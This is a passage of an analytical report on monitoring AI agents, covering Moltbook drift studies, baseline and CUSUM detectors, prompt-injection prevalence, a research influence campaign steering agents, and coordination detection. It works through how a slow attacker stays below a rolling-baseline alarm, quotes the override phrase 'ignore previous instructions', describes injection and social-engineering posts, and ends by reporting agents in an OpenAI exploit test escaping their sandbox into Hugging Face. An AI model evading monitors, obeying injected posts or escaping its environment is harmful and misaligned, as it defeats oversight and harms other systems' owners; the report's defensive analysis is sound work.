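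To test the effect of rewards, Feng and colleagues compared 3,528 agents' posts with the agents' self-descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.343 to 0.240, and 73.5% of the agents moved away from their descriptions. This drift is well documented, but its cause hasn't been established. The researchers attribute it to the votes, but they had no comparison group of similar agents without such a success. In a separate analysis, similarity also fell over agents' first five days of activity, regardless of the votes they received. New members also tend to introduce themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a self-description.

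### Different agents, same forum

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) found that the language within some communities became more uniform over 18 weeks, mainly because the mix of active agents changed. If agents had been adapting to local norms, those present longest should have converged the most. The study therefore repeated the measurement using only agents active in at least ten of the weeks, in the 31 communities that had enough of them. None of the communities that had converged overall showed significant convergence among these long-term members.

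Turnover on Moltbook was high enough to change the forum's average behaviour even if individual agents stayed the same. Ayan counted 73,750 agents that posted for the first time on 9 February alone. Of the 53,809 agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues saw act at least five times, 92.7% had fallen silent more than two days before the end of the 40-day study. Chen and colleagues found that comments became more positive as activity collapsed. The average score rose from 0.276 to 0.353 on a scale from −1 to 1. They suggest that casual and negative participants left first, which would have made the forum friendlier even if no agent had changed its tone.

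Following the same agents removes the effect of turnover but doesn't isolate learning. Ayan tracked 2,436 agents that had posted both transactions and conversation and were active for at least a week. Between the first and second halves of their activity, 59% shifted towards conversation and 19% towards transactions. Ayan could not tell from the data whether their owners had redirected them, perhaps because minting had become less profitable.

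### New instructions for everyone

When Moltbook edits its shared instruction files, all the agents that follow them can change behaviour on the same day. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six such edits. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became public, and relaxed its advice against following many accounts. Over the next week, daily posts rose by 160%, and the cryptocurrency share of the largest community rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. A redesign around 1 March told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts then fell by 48%, although the researchers had only four days of data after the change.

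Without a control group, such comparisons can make an instruction appear to cause changes that had other causes. On 14 February, Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues present this 83% drop as an effect of the rule. But cryptocurrency's share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all other posts also fell by about 79%, so the rule can have made little difference.

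The largest effect they report has a similar problem, because the instructions and the population both changed within two days. From 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. The published averages imply that comments per newcomer fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit, while the average number of posts stayed above the limit, at 3.57. Many of these newcomers probably came in the wave that arrived on 9 February, when nearly all posts were token commands, and agents that are minting tokens have little reason to comment.

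A new language model could have similarly broad effects. Some traits, such as an agreeable tone and a uniform vocabulary, persisted through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the models. If a developer updated a popular model, these traits might change in thousands of agents at once.

### An attacker who stays below the threshold

Continually updating the baseline can account for drift, but as Axelsson warned, it also lets an attacker shift behaviour so slowly that the baseline follows. Henshaw and Karmakar point out that attackers may spread their actions over time or mix them with activity that resembles normal use.

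Suppose a company's agents normally look up 1,000 customer records a day, and an attacker who controls some of them increases the total by 1.9% every day. The company uses a rolling baseline, an average that gives the latest day a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9:

$$m_t=0.1\,x_t+0.9\,m_{t-1}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the number of records on day *t* and *m*ₜ is the updated average. An alarm sounds when the day's number exceeds the previous average by more than 20%. If activity grows steadily at a daily rate *g*, the average grows at the same rate but lags behind, and the ratio between them settles at

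$$\frac{x_t}{m_{t-1}}=1+\frac{g}{0.1}$$

For *g* = 0.019, the ratio rises towards 1.19 but never exceeds it, so the alarm never sounds. After 90 days, the agents look up 5,441 records a day, more than five times the original number. Any growth rate up to 2% a day would go undetected, because 2% is the weight of 0.1 multiplied by the margin of 20%.

A fixed reference of 1,000 with the same 20% margin would trigger an alarm on day 10, when the number reaches 1,207. But it also flags legitimate growth. If the company expands from 100 agents to 125 and daily lookups rise to 1,250, the fixed reference will trigger an alarm every day until someone updates it. The rolling baseline will do so for two days and then treat the new level as normal, as it would if the increase were 250 stolen records a day.

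### Adding up small departures

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a persistent change before any single day looks remarkable. Factories have long used the method to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. The version that detects increases is

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-k\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

where *μ*₀ is the expected value and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Each day adds its excess over *μ*₀ + *k* to the sum, and a day below that level reduces the sum, though never to less than zero. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, whereas a steady rise accumulates.

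With *μ*₀ = 1,000, *k* = 25 and *h* = 250, the attacker's first day adds nothing to the sum, because 1,019 is within the allowance. The sum then grows to 13, 46, 100 and 173 before passing *h* on day 6 at 268. The alarm sounds when activity is 12% above normal, four days earlier than with the fixed 20% margin. Raising *k* or *h* would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

The method also works with the rolling average in place of *μ*₀, because a growing series stays above its own average day after day. In the example, the alarm then comes on day 7. But a more patient attacker can still avoid detection. If the allowance is always 2.5% of the rolling average, growth of 0.25% a day never triggers an alarm, yet it multiplies activity by about 2.5 in a year. With a fixed *μ*₀, any steady growth eventually triggers an alarm, even if it is legitimate.

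### Comparing agents with their peers

If one agent's lookups increase by 1.9% a day while its peer group's stay level, the agent will be 20% above its peers on day 10, just as with the fixed reference. But if a sales campaign makes the whole group busier, the comparison won't trigger an alert.

The table shows how each method responds to each source of drift.

| Source of drift | Rolling baseline | Fixed reference, including CUSUM with a fixed *μ*₀ | Peer-group comparison |
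|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Accepts gradual learning; may briefly flag a sudden new skill | Flags lasting changes until someone resets it | Flags early adopters, but not a skill that most peers share |
| Newcomers and departures | Adjusts after a delay | Flags a changed total even if no agent has changed | Works if newcomers have a suitable group of their own |
| Shared change of model or instructions | May flag the change briefly, then accepts it | Flags a large change until someone resets it | Stays quiet if all peers change together |
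| Attacker's gradual shift | Misses it if it is slow enough | Detects it eventually, unless someone resets the reference too soon | Detects it in a few agents, but misses it if the whole group shifts |

On Moltbook, the community in which an agent posts makes a poor peer group because it is a poor guide to what its members do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a genuine topical focus in only 12 of the 863 communities they could assess. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that the mismatch between communities' names and their content grew over time on Moltbook but remained comparatively stable on Reddit. Grouping agents by activity would work better, since an agent that mints tokens all day is a poor standard for one that discusses philosophy. An agent that starts minting may have changed groups legitimately, but a monitor that automatically reassigns it would make the same mistake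 as a rolling baseline.

Somebody therefore has to decide when to reset a reference or move an agent to another group. A company that runs its own agents can prepare by recording the date of every model update, instruction change, new skill and edit to an agent's memory. If lookups rise in all agents on the day of a recorded update, the company can check whether the update explains the rise. If lookups rise gradually in one agent with no recorded change, the company should examine that agent's traces before letting the baseline adjust.

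## Moltbook: attacks, pranks and security research in one feed

Estimates of how much of Moltbook's content was hostile range from under 3% to nearly 30%. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, by Riegler and Gautam (2026), gives the lowest, finding prompt injections in 2.6% of posts. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published paper by Keane (2026), a master's student, puts prompt injection at 10.07%. *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), classified 18.28% of posts as harmful, and Zerhoudi and colleagues put harmful content at 27.6%. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), reports that 28.7% of content touched on safety themes. It attributes 31.9% of attacks to social engineering (manipulating a target by persuasion or pretence) and 3.7% to prompt injection, and says that attack posts received six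 times the engagement of normal ones.

The samples, labelling methods and denominators all differ.

| Study | Sample | Labelling method | Human check | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28 to 31 January | Text patterns | None described | 2.6% of posts contained prompt injection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January to 5 February | Keywords for themes, text patterns for attacks | None described | 28.7% of posts; 31.9% and 3.7% of 15,915 pattern matches |
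| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | Language model | About 400 posts, plus expert review of posts flagged as malicious | 18.28% of posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, 27 January to 9 March | Similarity to 44,376 labelled posts | Two people labelled those 44,376 posts | 27.6% of posts and comments were toxic, manipulative or malicious |
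| Keane | 66,419 posts and 70,595 comments, collected from February | Keywords | 500 items | 10.07% of posts and comments contained prompt injection, broadly defined |

### Topics, phrases and intentions

The 28.7% figure in *Agents in the Wild* is based on topics. The six themes include consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, so the figure includes agents wondering whether they were conscious or warning others about malware. Zhang and colleagues looked for attacks with a separate set of text patterns, which matched 15,915 times. If every match was in a different post or comment, that is about 3.3% of the total.

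The 31.9% and 3.7% are shares of those matches. They don't support the paper's claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, because they measure how often text matched each set of patterns, not whether the attacks worked. The 3.7% corresponds to about 590 matches. But in another scan of the same data, the researchers found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", a classic sign of prompt injection, though a warning that quotes the phrase would match too.

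The comparison of engagement is also weak. Attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, but four posts with a combined score of 2.77 million account for more than half of the attack posts' total score, even if all 15,915 matches came from separate posts. The scores also look unreliable. The highest, 730,718, is 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. A manifesto titled "Total Purge" has a score of 65,306 in Riegler and Gautam's report and 190 in *Agents in the Wild*. One post that Zhang and colleagues list as an attack described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it, so some scores may reflect vote fraud.

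10a Labs used a model to classify the posts, which required judging intent as well as wording. The model labelled 12.88% of posts manipulative, a class that includes fear appeals, excessive flattery and anti-human rhetoric. These made up 70% of the harmful posts, and human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this class. Only 1.48% of posts were malicious, meaning they contained scams, credential theft or other explicit exploitation.

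How far a monitoring team should trust its alarms depends on which of these figures it uses as the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 96% of its alarms will be correct if 18.28% of posts are hostile, but only about 60% will be if 1.48% are.

Zerhoudi and colleagues defined "malicious" content almost identically but put its share at 7.2%. Their sample covered almost a month more, and 84% of it was comments. They used text similarity to extend the human labels from posts to comments, and they give no error rate for the resulting labels in their description of the method. More than half of the items they labelled malicious were about economic topics such as tokens and deals, so the cryptocurrency wave probably contributed a lot to the figure.

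In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used a word list to find posts that might prompt an agent to act, such as those with imperatives, commands or outside links, and flagged 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Installation instructions for a useful tool would count. The figure's closeness to the 18.28% from 10a Labs is a coincidence.

Keane counts embedded marketing as prompt injection, and 65% of the cases he categorised were attempts to give an agent a new persona. His first collection had 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, a rate of 8.8%, but he reports it as 18.85%. By those counts, the rate did not fall to the 10.07% he found in a larger collection, although he reports a fall and attributes the high first figure to a single busy account.

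### Why the figures cannot be combined

Averaging these percentages would mix topics with intentions, and shares of posts with shares of pattern matches. It would also count some posts more than once, because Zhang and colleagues used the public archive that Riegler and Gautam maintain.

Even for prompt injection alone, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 80. The rate is 2.6% of posts for Riegler and Gautam, 10.07% of posts and comments for Keane, and about 0.12% of posts and comments for *Agents in the Wild*, which found about 590 matches.

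Incomplete collection adds to the problem. Riegler and Gautam had fewer than half of the 44,091 posts that Moltbook reported at the time. They found 60 posts by the account thehackerman, nearly all duplicates with hidden requests to upvote the post and follow another account. 10a Labs found 1,884 posts of this kind from thehackerman and a second account, Hackerclaw, on 31 January alone. That is almost four times as many as all the prompt injections in Riegler and Gautam's sample. To compare the methods properly, researchers would have to apply them to the same posts, using one definition and labels from people who had not seen the results.

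### A few busy accounts and many small ones

*When Agents Talk* also examines whether hostile activity came from many actors or a few. The same two accounts ran another campaign that day, with 4,999 posts in one minute. Together the campaigns produced 7,179 posts. If the classifier counted all of them as harmful, they make up 17% of the harmful posts over 17 days. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts.

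The malicious posts were also partly concentrated in a few accounts. 10a Labs grouped them by content, and three of the seven largest groups, with 477 posts in total, came from at most five accounts. But another of the seven, which promoted cryptocurrency scams, had 112 posts from 112 accounts, which could belong to anywhere from one to 112 people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful content in their sample.

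Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, writes that one malicious actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection that researchers observed. This seems to misread Riegler and Gautam. They attribute 17 of 28 comments with embedded commands and 18 of 21 matches for manipulation to one account, but their most prolific author of prompt injections, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the 506 prompt injection posts, or 12%.

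Blocking a handful of accounts would therefore have removed a noticeable share of the hostile content, but most of it would have remained.

### A research project that looked like an attack

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, used Moltbook posts to draw other people's agents to a website. In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, its researchers say they wanted to learn how many agents were really active, where they ran and whether posts could steer them. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato.

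The posts invited agents to open a link. The linked page was harmless but recorded connection data, including the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and reveals its approximate location. In less than a week, the researchers logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

Zenity's researchers used methods much like a spammer's. They tested wording on their own agents, posted from several accounts and used those accounts to upvote the posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's accounts. When Moltbook suspended an account for repeating a post, the researchers varied the text. They call the project a "controlled influence campaign".

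A filter for typical injection phrases would have caught mainly the posts that failed to influence agents. In the laboratory tests, agents largely ignored posts that looked like simple prompt injections and responded better to posts that resembled ordinary discussion.

Zenity Labs counts each IP address as one agent, which is an approximation. Several agents can share an address, one agent can use several, and a person or a search engine's crawler might have opened the same link. The researchers argue that an attacker could have used the same route to deliver harmful instructions. This is plausible, but an agent that opens a page may still refuse to follow the instructions on it. The researchers did not test whether agents on strangers' computers would follow harmful instructions, and it is hard to see how they could have done so responsibly.

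The project was research because of its purpose, its limits and the public report at the end, but these don't establish that the researchers had permission. Their report mentions no consent from the agents' owners and no advance notice to Moltbook. It says the campaign used "only intended platform capabilities", but people don't have permission to use a feature for any purpose just because it works as designed. The researchers also worked around the duplicate check and the platform's model of one agent per person. Other agents republished variations of the posts, so the researchers could not fully control how far the campaign spread.

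Parts of this project therefore probably went beyond the authorised scope. Like Zenity, a researcher at the security company Tenable used deception for research, joining Moltbook disguised as a bot and describing the experience in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*.

### Instructed manipulators, jokes and talk about attacks

Some accounts tried to manipulate agents for no disclosed research purpose. One, named AdolfHitler, posted the 17 comments with embedded commands. It told readers that their hesitation was only "trained compliance", then gave them a command that would make them follow the account. In Simula's article, Riegler says that people had instructed this account and thehackerman to behave as they did.

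Humans probably directed the floods of near-identical posts. But the researchers had no records from the agents' owners, and strangers could have written the posts while Moltbook's database was exposed. The motive is even harder to establish. A request for upvotes and followers could be a prank, a test or preparation for a scam. In each case, an agent that complied would have given a vote or a follow that its owner had not chosen.

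Intent can be just as unclear in a single post. In one that 10a Labs classed as credential theft, an agent complained that its human was always sharing API keys, then asked, "What are some of your secret API keys?" The post reads like a joke, but if an agent replied with a real key, anyone who read the reply could use it. Brach and colleagues consider Moltbook more of a "harmless slopocalypse" than a catastrophe, but they found that agents had posted keys, passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, which an agent can do without being attacked.

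Many other posts only discussed attacks. 10a Labs grouped 4,943 heavily commented posts by topic, and the third-largest group was about whether agents could trust the code they installed. A post that warns about a malicious tool may quote the tool's instructions, so a keyword filter can flag the warning as an attack.

The post about the voting flaw is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues call it both a bug report and an attack tutorial, since other agents could have run its code. Publishing the code made an attack easier, but the attack would have begun only if someone had run it to cast a burst of fraudulent votes. *Agents in the Wild* also lists a post titled "AI Agent Security Research" among the attacks. It contained a hidden instruction to reply with a code word, which would have revealed which agents followed such instructions. The results could help a researcher warn owners or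 an attacker find easy targets.

### Which evidence separates the cases, and when it arrives

The table compares Zenity's campaign, the posts that requested upvotes and followers, and the post about the voting flaw. The last column shows when Moltbook could have obtained each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Zenity's campaign | Requests for upvotes and followers | Post about the voting flaw | When Moltbook could know |
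|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action requested | Open a link | Upvote a post and follow an account | None, but it included working code | In real time, from the text |
| Data collected | IP addresses and visits | None reported | None reported | Later, because the outside server holds the data |
| Consent | None reported | None reported | Unnecessary for discussion; necessary for running the code on Moltbook | In real time for its own consent; later for that of agents' owners |
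| Harm | None reported | Distorted votes and a cluttered feed | Depends on whether anyone ran the code | In real time for votes and flooding; later for damage to owners |
| Repetition | Varied posts from several accounts | Thousands of near-identical posts | One post reported | Within minutes for copies; later for varied posts |
| Disclosure | Public report afterwards | None reported | The post itself disclosed the flaw | In real time only with advance notice |

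What a post asks agents to do is the best evidence for separating discussion from the other cases. It helps little in telling a test from an attack, because both may ask an agent to open a link. Even a risky request can resemble normal use of the site. 10a Labs counts as malicious a post that told agents to download an instruction file from an unfamiliar server and store it with their skills, but agents also join Moltbook by installing an instruction file from a server. The relevant difference is who controls the file and whether the agent's owner has agreed to trust that party.

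The data collected would be better evidence of the purpose, but Moltbook has access only to the link. Moltbook could open the page, but a page that looks harmless can still record every visitor, and its operator can change it after the check. 10a Labs found a group of 63 malicious posts from 37 accounts that it labelled "IP Address Harvesting Scam". Zenity's posts would fit that description fairly well, although the researchers collected the addresses for a map.

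Repetition is quick to spot but sometimes misleading. Flagging repeated posts would catch both Zenity's campaign and the upvote requests but miss a single post that steals a wallet's recovery phrase. A lack of reported harm doesn't prove safety either, because none of the prevalence studies measured what happened to agents after they read a hostile post, and 10a Labs says it did not try to. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant, but a compliant reply is weak evidence of what the agent did, as is an agent's announcement that it has saved a tip.

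Consent and disclosure are the strongest evidence of a legitimate test if Moltbook has them before the test begins. If Zenity had told Moltbook in advance which accounts and link it would use, what data it would record and when it would finish, Moltbook could have checked each post against that plan as it appeared. It could also have stopped the campaign when the posts departed from the plan or other agents began to copy them. Telling Moltbook would still not have meant that the agents' owners had consented. A report published afterwards helps readers judge what happened, but it comes too late for a moderator. A claim to be testing that is made only after someone has noticed the activity is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can make it too.

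If Zenity gave Moltbook no advance notice, Moltbook would have been right to remove Zenity's posts or block their link, even though the project later proved to be research. A moderator doesn't have to decide whether someone is a researcher, a prankster or a thief before limiting their undisclosed activity that steers other people's agents. If that person later provides evidence of an authorised test, the moderator can restore the account.

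## Moltbook: finding coordination that no single account reveals

Four Moltbook accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments that Li collected from the forum's first ten days. Any monitor that counts comments would flag each account, but only comparing the accounts can suggest that they are coordinated. On 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February.

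Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. The gaps between their comments support this only if unrelated accounts rarely comment so close together.

### What independent accounts would do

A null model describes the pattern we would expect if accounts acted independently of one another. The observed pattern is evidence of coordination only if it clearly differs from it.

The four accounts replied an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared. Suppose that their response times were independent and followed an exponential distribution, in which an account that has not yet replied is equally likely to do so in any coming second. The gap between two accounts then also follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 minutes, so

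$$P(\text{gap}<1\text{ minute})=1-e^{-1/12}\approx 0.08$$

Only about 8% of pairs would fall within a minute, and the median gap would be 8.3 minutes. By comparison, the observed figures of 75.6% and 12 seconds look like strong evidence of coordination.

This calculation is only illustrative, because response times on Moltbook are not exponential. Brach and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was 34.2 seconds, while the mean was about 1.4 hours. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of about an hour.

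The gaps between accounts' replies depend heavily on the shape of the distribution of response times. Two unrelated scripts watching the feed of new posts could each answer 90% of posts at a random moment in the first half-minute and the rest after almost two hours. Each script's mean response time would still be 12 minutes, but at least 81% of the gaps between their replies would be under a minute, and the median gap would be about 11 seconds. Two independent accounts could therefore produce figures close to those of the four accounts. To rule this out, Li would have needed to compare the gaps with each account's full distribution of response times.

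### One operator, or several?

The short gaps could have an innocent explanation. The agents may be triggered by the same post, wake on the same schedule, or run on the same model and choose the same posts to answer. Of the posts these accounts commented on, 97–99% had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. Li treats this preference as a strategy, but any fast commenter would show it, because new posts have had little time to collect votes.

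The burst on 5 February is harder to dismiss. Moltbook shortened the recommended interval between visits to 30 minutes that day, which could have made many agents busier at once, but that change can't explain more than 118,000 comments from four accounts, an average of more than one per second. The four accounts' share of comments then fell suddenly from 32.1% to 0.5%. This drop is less informative because Li collected every comment only until 5 February and then favoured posts with many comments.

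Zhang and colleagues also provide a link between accounts that does not depend on timing. Three of the four accounts wrote posts urging agents towards "awakening" or "autonomy", and those posts all scored above 585,000, among the four highest scores on the forum. The similar themes and implausible scores suggest a connection, although someone else could have inflated the votes.

Li converted the comments to embeddings and found that the four accounts' texts were more varied than the norm. The mean similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157, compared with 0.258 for 200 randomly chosen commenters. Li calls this result "counter to the single-operator hypothesis" and suggests either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts, despite having said that the timing established a single controller.

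Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. That would fit a shared source of text, but comments from unrelated accounts might be just as similar, and Li does not report that figure. The evidence shows heavy automation and makes some connection between the accounts likely, but it does not establish that one person ran them.

### Choosing which coincidences to allow

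Researchers who study human social media face the same difficulty. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four null models on 26 information operations, which are campaigns that use coordinated accounts to manipulate public debate. Each null model keeps what the accounts did but redraws the times at random. The table shows the share of 199 account networks in which a practical algorithm should easily detect the remaining signal.

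| Where the null model draws the new times from | Coincidence it allows for | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole period covered by one type of action | Activity in the same overall period | 84% |
| Each account's own active period | Accounts that are active in the same weeks | 81% |
| The same date, at hours typical for the account | Similar daily routines | 54% |
| The times when any account acted on the same item | Shared reactions to a popular post, hashtag or link | 36% |

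The model in the last row controls for the possibility that a shared post triggered both accounts, but it can also hide real coordination. If only two accounts in the data commented on a post, the model can draw only from those two comment times, so even a suspiciously short gap looks normal. With this model, half of the networks showed no signal.

Iannucci and colleagues also found that their algorithms nearly always returned an unusually dense cluster of accounts, even when it was not the operation they were looking for. When they pooled all types of action, a median of 4% to 22% of the returned accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Finding a dense cluster on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence by itself.

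Very active accounts create another problem because they overlap by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) allowed for each account's activity and each item's popularity. In one campaign, the similarity expected by chance between two equally active accounts was about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times and above 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag very active pairs even if they weren't coordinating. Across nine campaigns, their best method's score for ranking campaign accounts above ordinary ones averaged about 0.75 but ranged from 0.34 to 1, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

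Similar tests are possible for AI agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) compares measurements from groups of agents with the same measurements on shuffled data.

Without a null model, estimates of coordination are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734 of Moltbook's agents, or 13.7%, and concluded that nearly one in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign. The signs were duplicate texts, posting in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names and replies to an agent's own posts. However, the 1,183 agents that replied to their own posts could have done so without coordinating with anyone. In the largest operation they describe, 136 accounts posted the same token-minting command 2,411 times, but anyone who wants to mint that token has to post that command.

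The study also found 160 pairs of agents whose posting windows overlapped by more than half. The closest pair shared 61 of the 64 windows in which either was active. A single timer on one computer could produce that overlap. The forum had about 372 million possible pairs at the time, so some matches would arise by chance, but the study does not estimate how many. Only 20 agents showed three or more of the signs.

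### A baseline for 90,704 agents

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) measures the population as a whole. Its framework covers agents' positions in the network of replies and mentions, the spread of phrases, and the quality of joint technical work. Yee and Koh applied it to 2.73 million interactions that 90,704 active agents had between 28 January and 20 February.

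For the network, they gave each agent five features:

- how much other agents interacted with it;
- how much it interacted with them;
- how often it connected agents who were otherwise far apart;
- how closely its contacts were linked to one another;
- how prominent those contacts were.

An algorithm then sorted the agents into six groups, putting 93.5% of them in a single low-activity group. The groups were well separated, scoring 0.91 out of 1, but Yee and Koh acknowledge that the large, uniform group inflated this score. A different grouping method agreed only moderately with the first.

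To study spread, the researchers looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They found 10,323 such "cascades" and classed 97% as text or memes and only six as behaviour. The framework has no null model for agents who use the same phrase without having read each other, which must be common for two-word phrases. The two statistical models also give conflicting results. In one, an agent's chance of adopting a phrase rises until it has encountered the phrase about 22 times. In the other, each further encounter is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption.

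For joint work, Yee and Koh did use a comparison group. They matched 164 technical threads, each with at least three agents and five comments over at least 30 minutes, to single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities. They scored the threads for code, tests, valid syntax and the quality of comments, and the group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower. The researchers concede that harder problems may attract more agents. A useful discussion without code would also score badly. The comparison measures whether working together helped, not whether the agents acted independently.

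A monitor could still use these measurements as a baseline for later weeks. If hundreds of agents left the quiet group overnight and began replying to the same few accounts, the change would deserve attention even if each agent had sent only a handful of replies.

### MoltGraph and the problem of popular posts

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records 30 days of Moltbook as a graph. Its nodes include 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts, linked by dated actions such as commenting and upvoting. The researchers also saved the forum's feeds about twice a day to estimate which posts were visible.

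Their rule counts a coordination episode whenever at least five agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.8 agents and a duration of four minutes. This rule has no null model either. Li's totals for Moltbook's first two weeks work out to about 17 comments per post, so five unrelated agents could easily comment on or upvote a popular post within the same ten minutes.

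Mukherjee and colleagues compared the posts in these episodes with others from the same community and around the same time. The coordinated posts received 506% more engagement in their first five days and were 243% more visible in the saved feeds. Much of the engagement difference follows from the rule, which selects posts that quickly attract several agents. The researchers describe both figures as associations, not effects of coordination.

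Some of the counts are also puzzling. Lowering the minimum from five agents to three should make episodes easier to find, but with the same ten-minute window the number of episodes fell from 5,479 to 5,010. The researchers merge overlapping windows, which might explain the fall, but they do not discuss it. They also list 13 episodes on comments with an average of 4.15 agents, although their rule requires at least five.

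MoltGraph's ownership records, which might help to identify coordinated accounts, look unreliable. They link 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's founder, while no other X account has more than four. The researchers explain that he created many agents for maintenance and testing. But the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion all carry his handle, so either he ran all ten or the records contain an error. When the researchers excluded activity linked to the system, the difference in engagement fell to 365% and the difference in visibility to 105%.

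The busiest pair of agents shows what a null model would add. Subtext wrote 2,204 comments and cybercentry wrote 1,671, and both commented on 211 of the same posts. If each comment had gone to a different post chosen at random, they would have had about 64 posts in common. Popularity would explain at least part of the excess, because comments cluster on popular posts. A null model that kept each post's popularity would therefore predict more than 64 shared posts.

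MoltGraph also labels suspicious activity by combining Moltbook's own spam flags with bursts of engagement. Nobody independently checked these labels, and agents without one may still be harmful. The paper does not test a detector, so it provides no false-positive rate.

### Why a shared model makes the total less reliable

A population baseline can reveal changes that are too small to notice in any one agent. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each sends an average of 20 requests a day to outside servers, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker then makes every agent send one extra request a day, which is a rise of only 0.2 standard deviations for each agent. If the agents vary independently, their daily total averages 4,000 requests with a standard deviation of 5 × √200, or about 71. The 200 extra requests therefore put the total about 2.8 standard deviations above average.

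Agents that share a model are less likely to vary independently. They may react alike to the same message, and an update can change them all on the same day. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' daily counts, the standard deviation of the total becomes

$$5\sqrt{200\,(1+199\rho)}$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the total from 71 to 234. The attacker's extra requests then amount to only 0.9 standard deviations, so the total no longer stands out.

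Matching behaviour is also less surprising when agents share a model. If each agent takes some odd action in response to 1% of posts, two agents that react independently will both take it on 0.01% of the posts they both read, while two that always react identically will both take it on 1%, a hundred times as often. Most real pairs probably fall in between, because agents have different personalities and memories, and the model's output varies randomly.

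The archive that Yee and Koh used does not record which model runs each agent, so nobody can use it to correct for this. A company knows which models its agents use, so it can compare a suspicious group with other agents that run the same model and read the same material. It can also count how many agents contact a server that none of them has used before. In the example, 200 agents contacting a new server on one day would be obvious even if their total traffic looked normal. The company would still have to check whether a legitimate update had sent them there.

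### From coordination to attack

Agents can coordinate without being hostile. Messages between agents can show whether they coordinated, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents used, but a company's own agents also message each other to divide up work. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore treat coordination only as a sign of risk. They recommend measuring its effect on what others see and then having a person review the evidence.

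The reviewer would need to know what the group was trying to achieve and who had agreed to it. Several agents with one owner can legitimately answer questions in a forum if the forum allows it and readers can see that they belong together. The same comments become deceptive if the accounts pose as independent to make an opinion look popular. The reviewer can also look at what the group does when it reaches a posting limit. A cooperative group will stop or ask for permission rather than evade the forum's rules by moving to new accounts.

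The flood of comments from the four Moltbook accounts is well documented, but the accounts' instructions and purpose are not. Before calling it a coordinated attack, an investigator would want the owners' instructions, the login records and evidence of what the comments were meant to achieve.

Permission also has to cover the combined result of agents' actions. Permission for one company agent to read a customer list and for another to upload files to an outside server does not allow the two to work together to send the list outside the company.

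## OpenAI and Hugging Face: when attacking is the assigned task

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, so hostile-looking actions were normal for them, and staff who investigated an alarm could easily attribute it to the test. In its incident report of 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

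### What the agents were allowed to attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a piece of software with a specified vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The agent is told to use only the specified vulnerability and that any other route will count as a failure.

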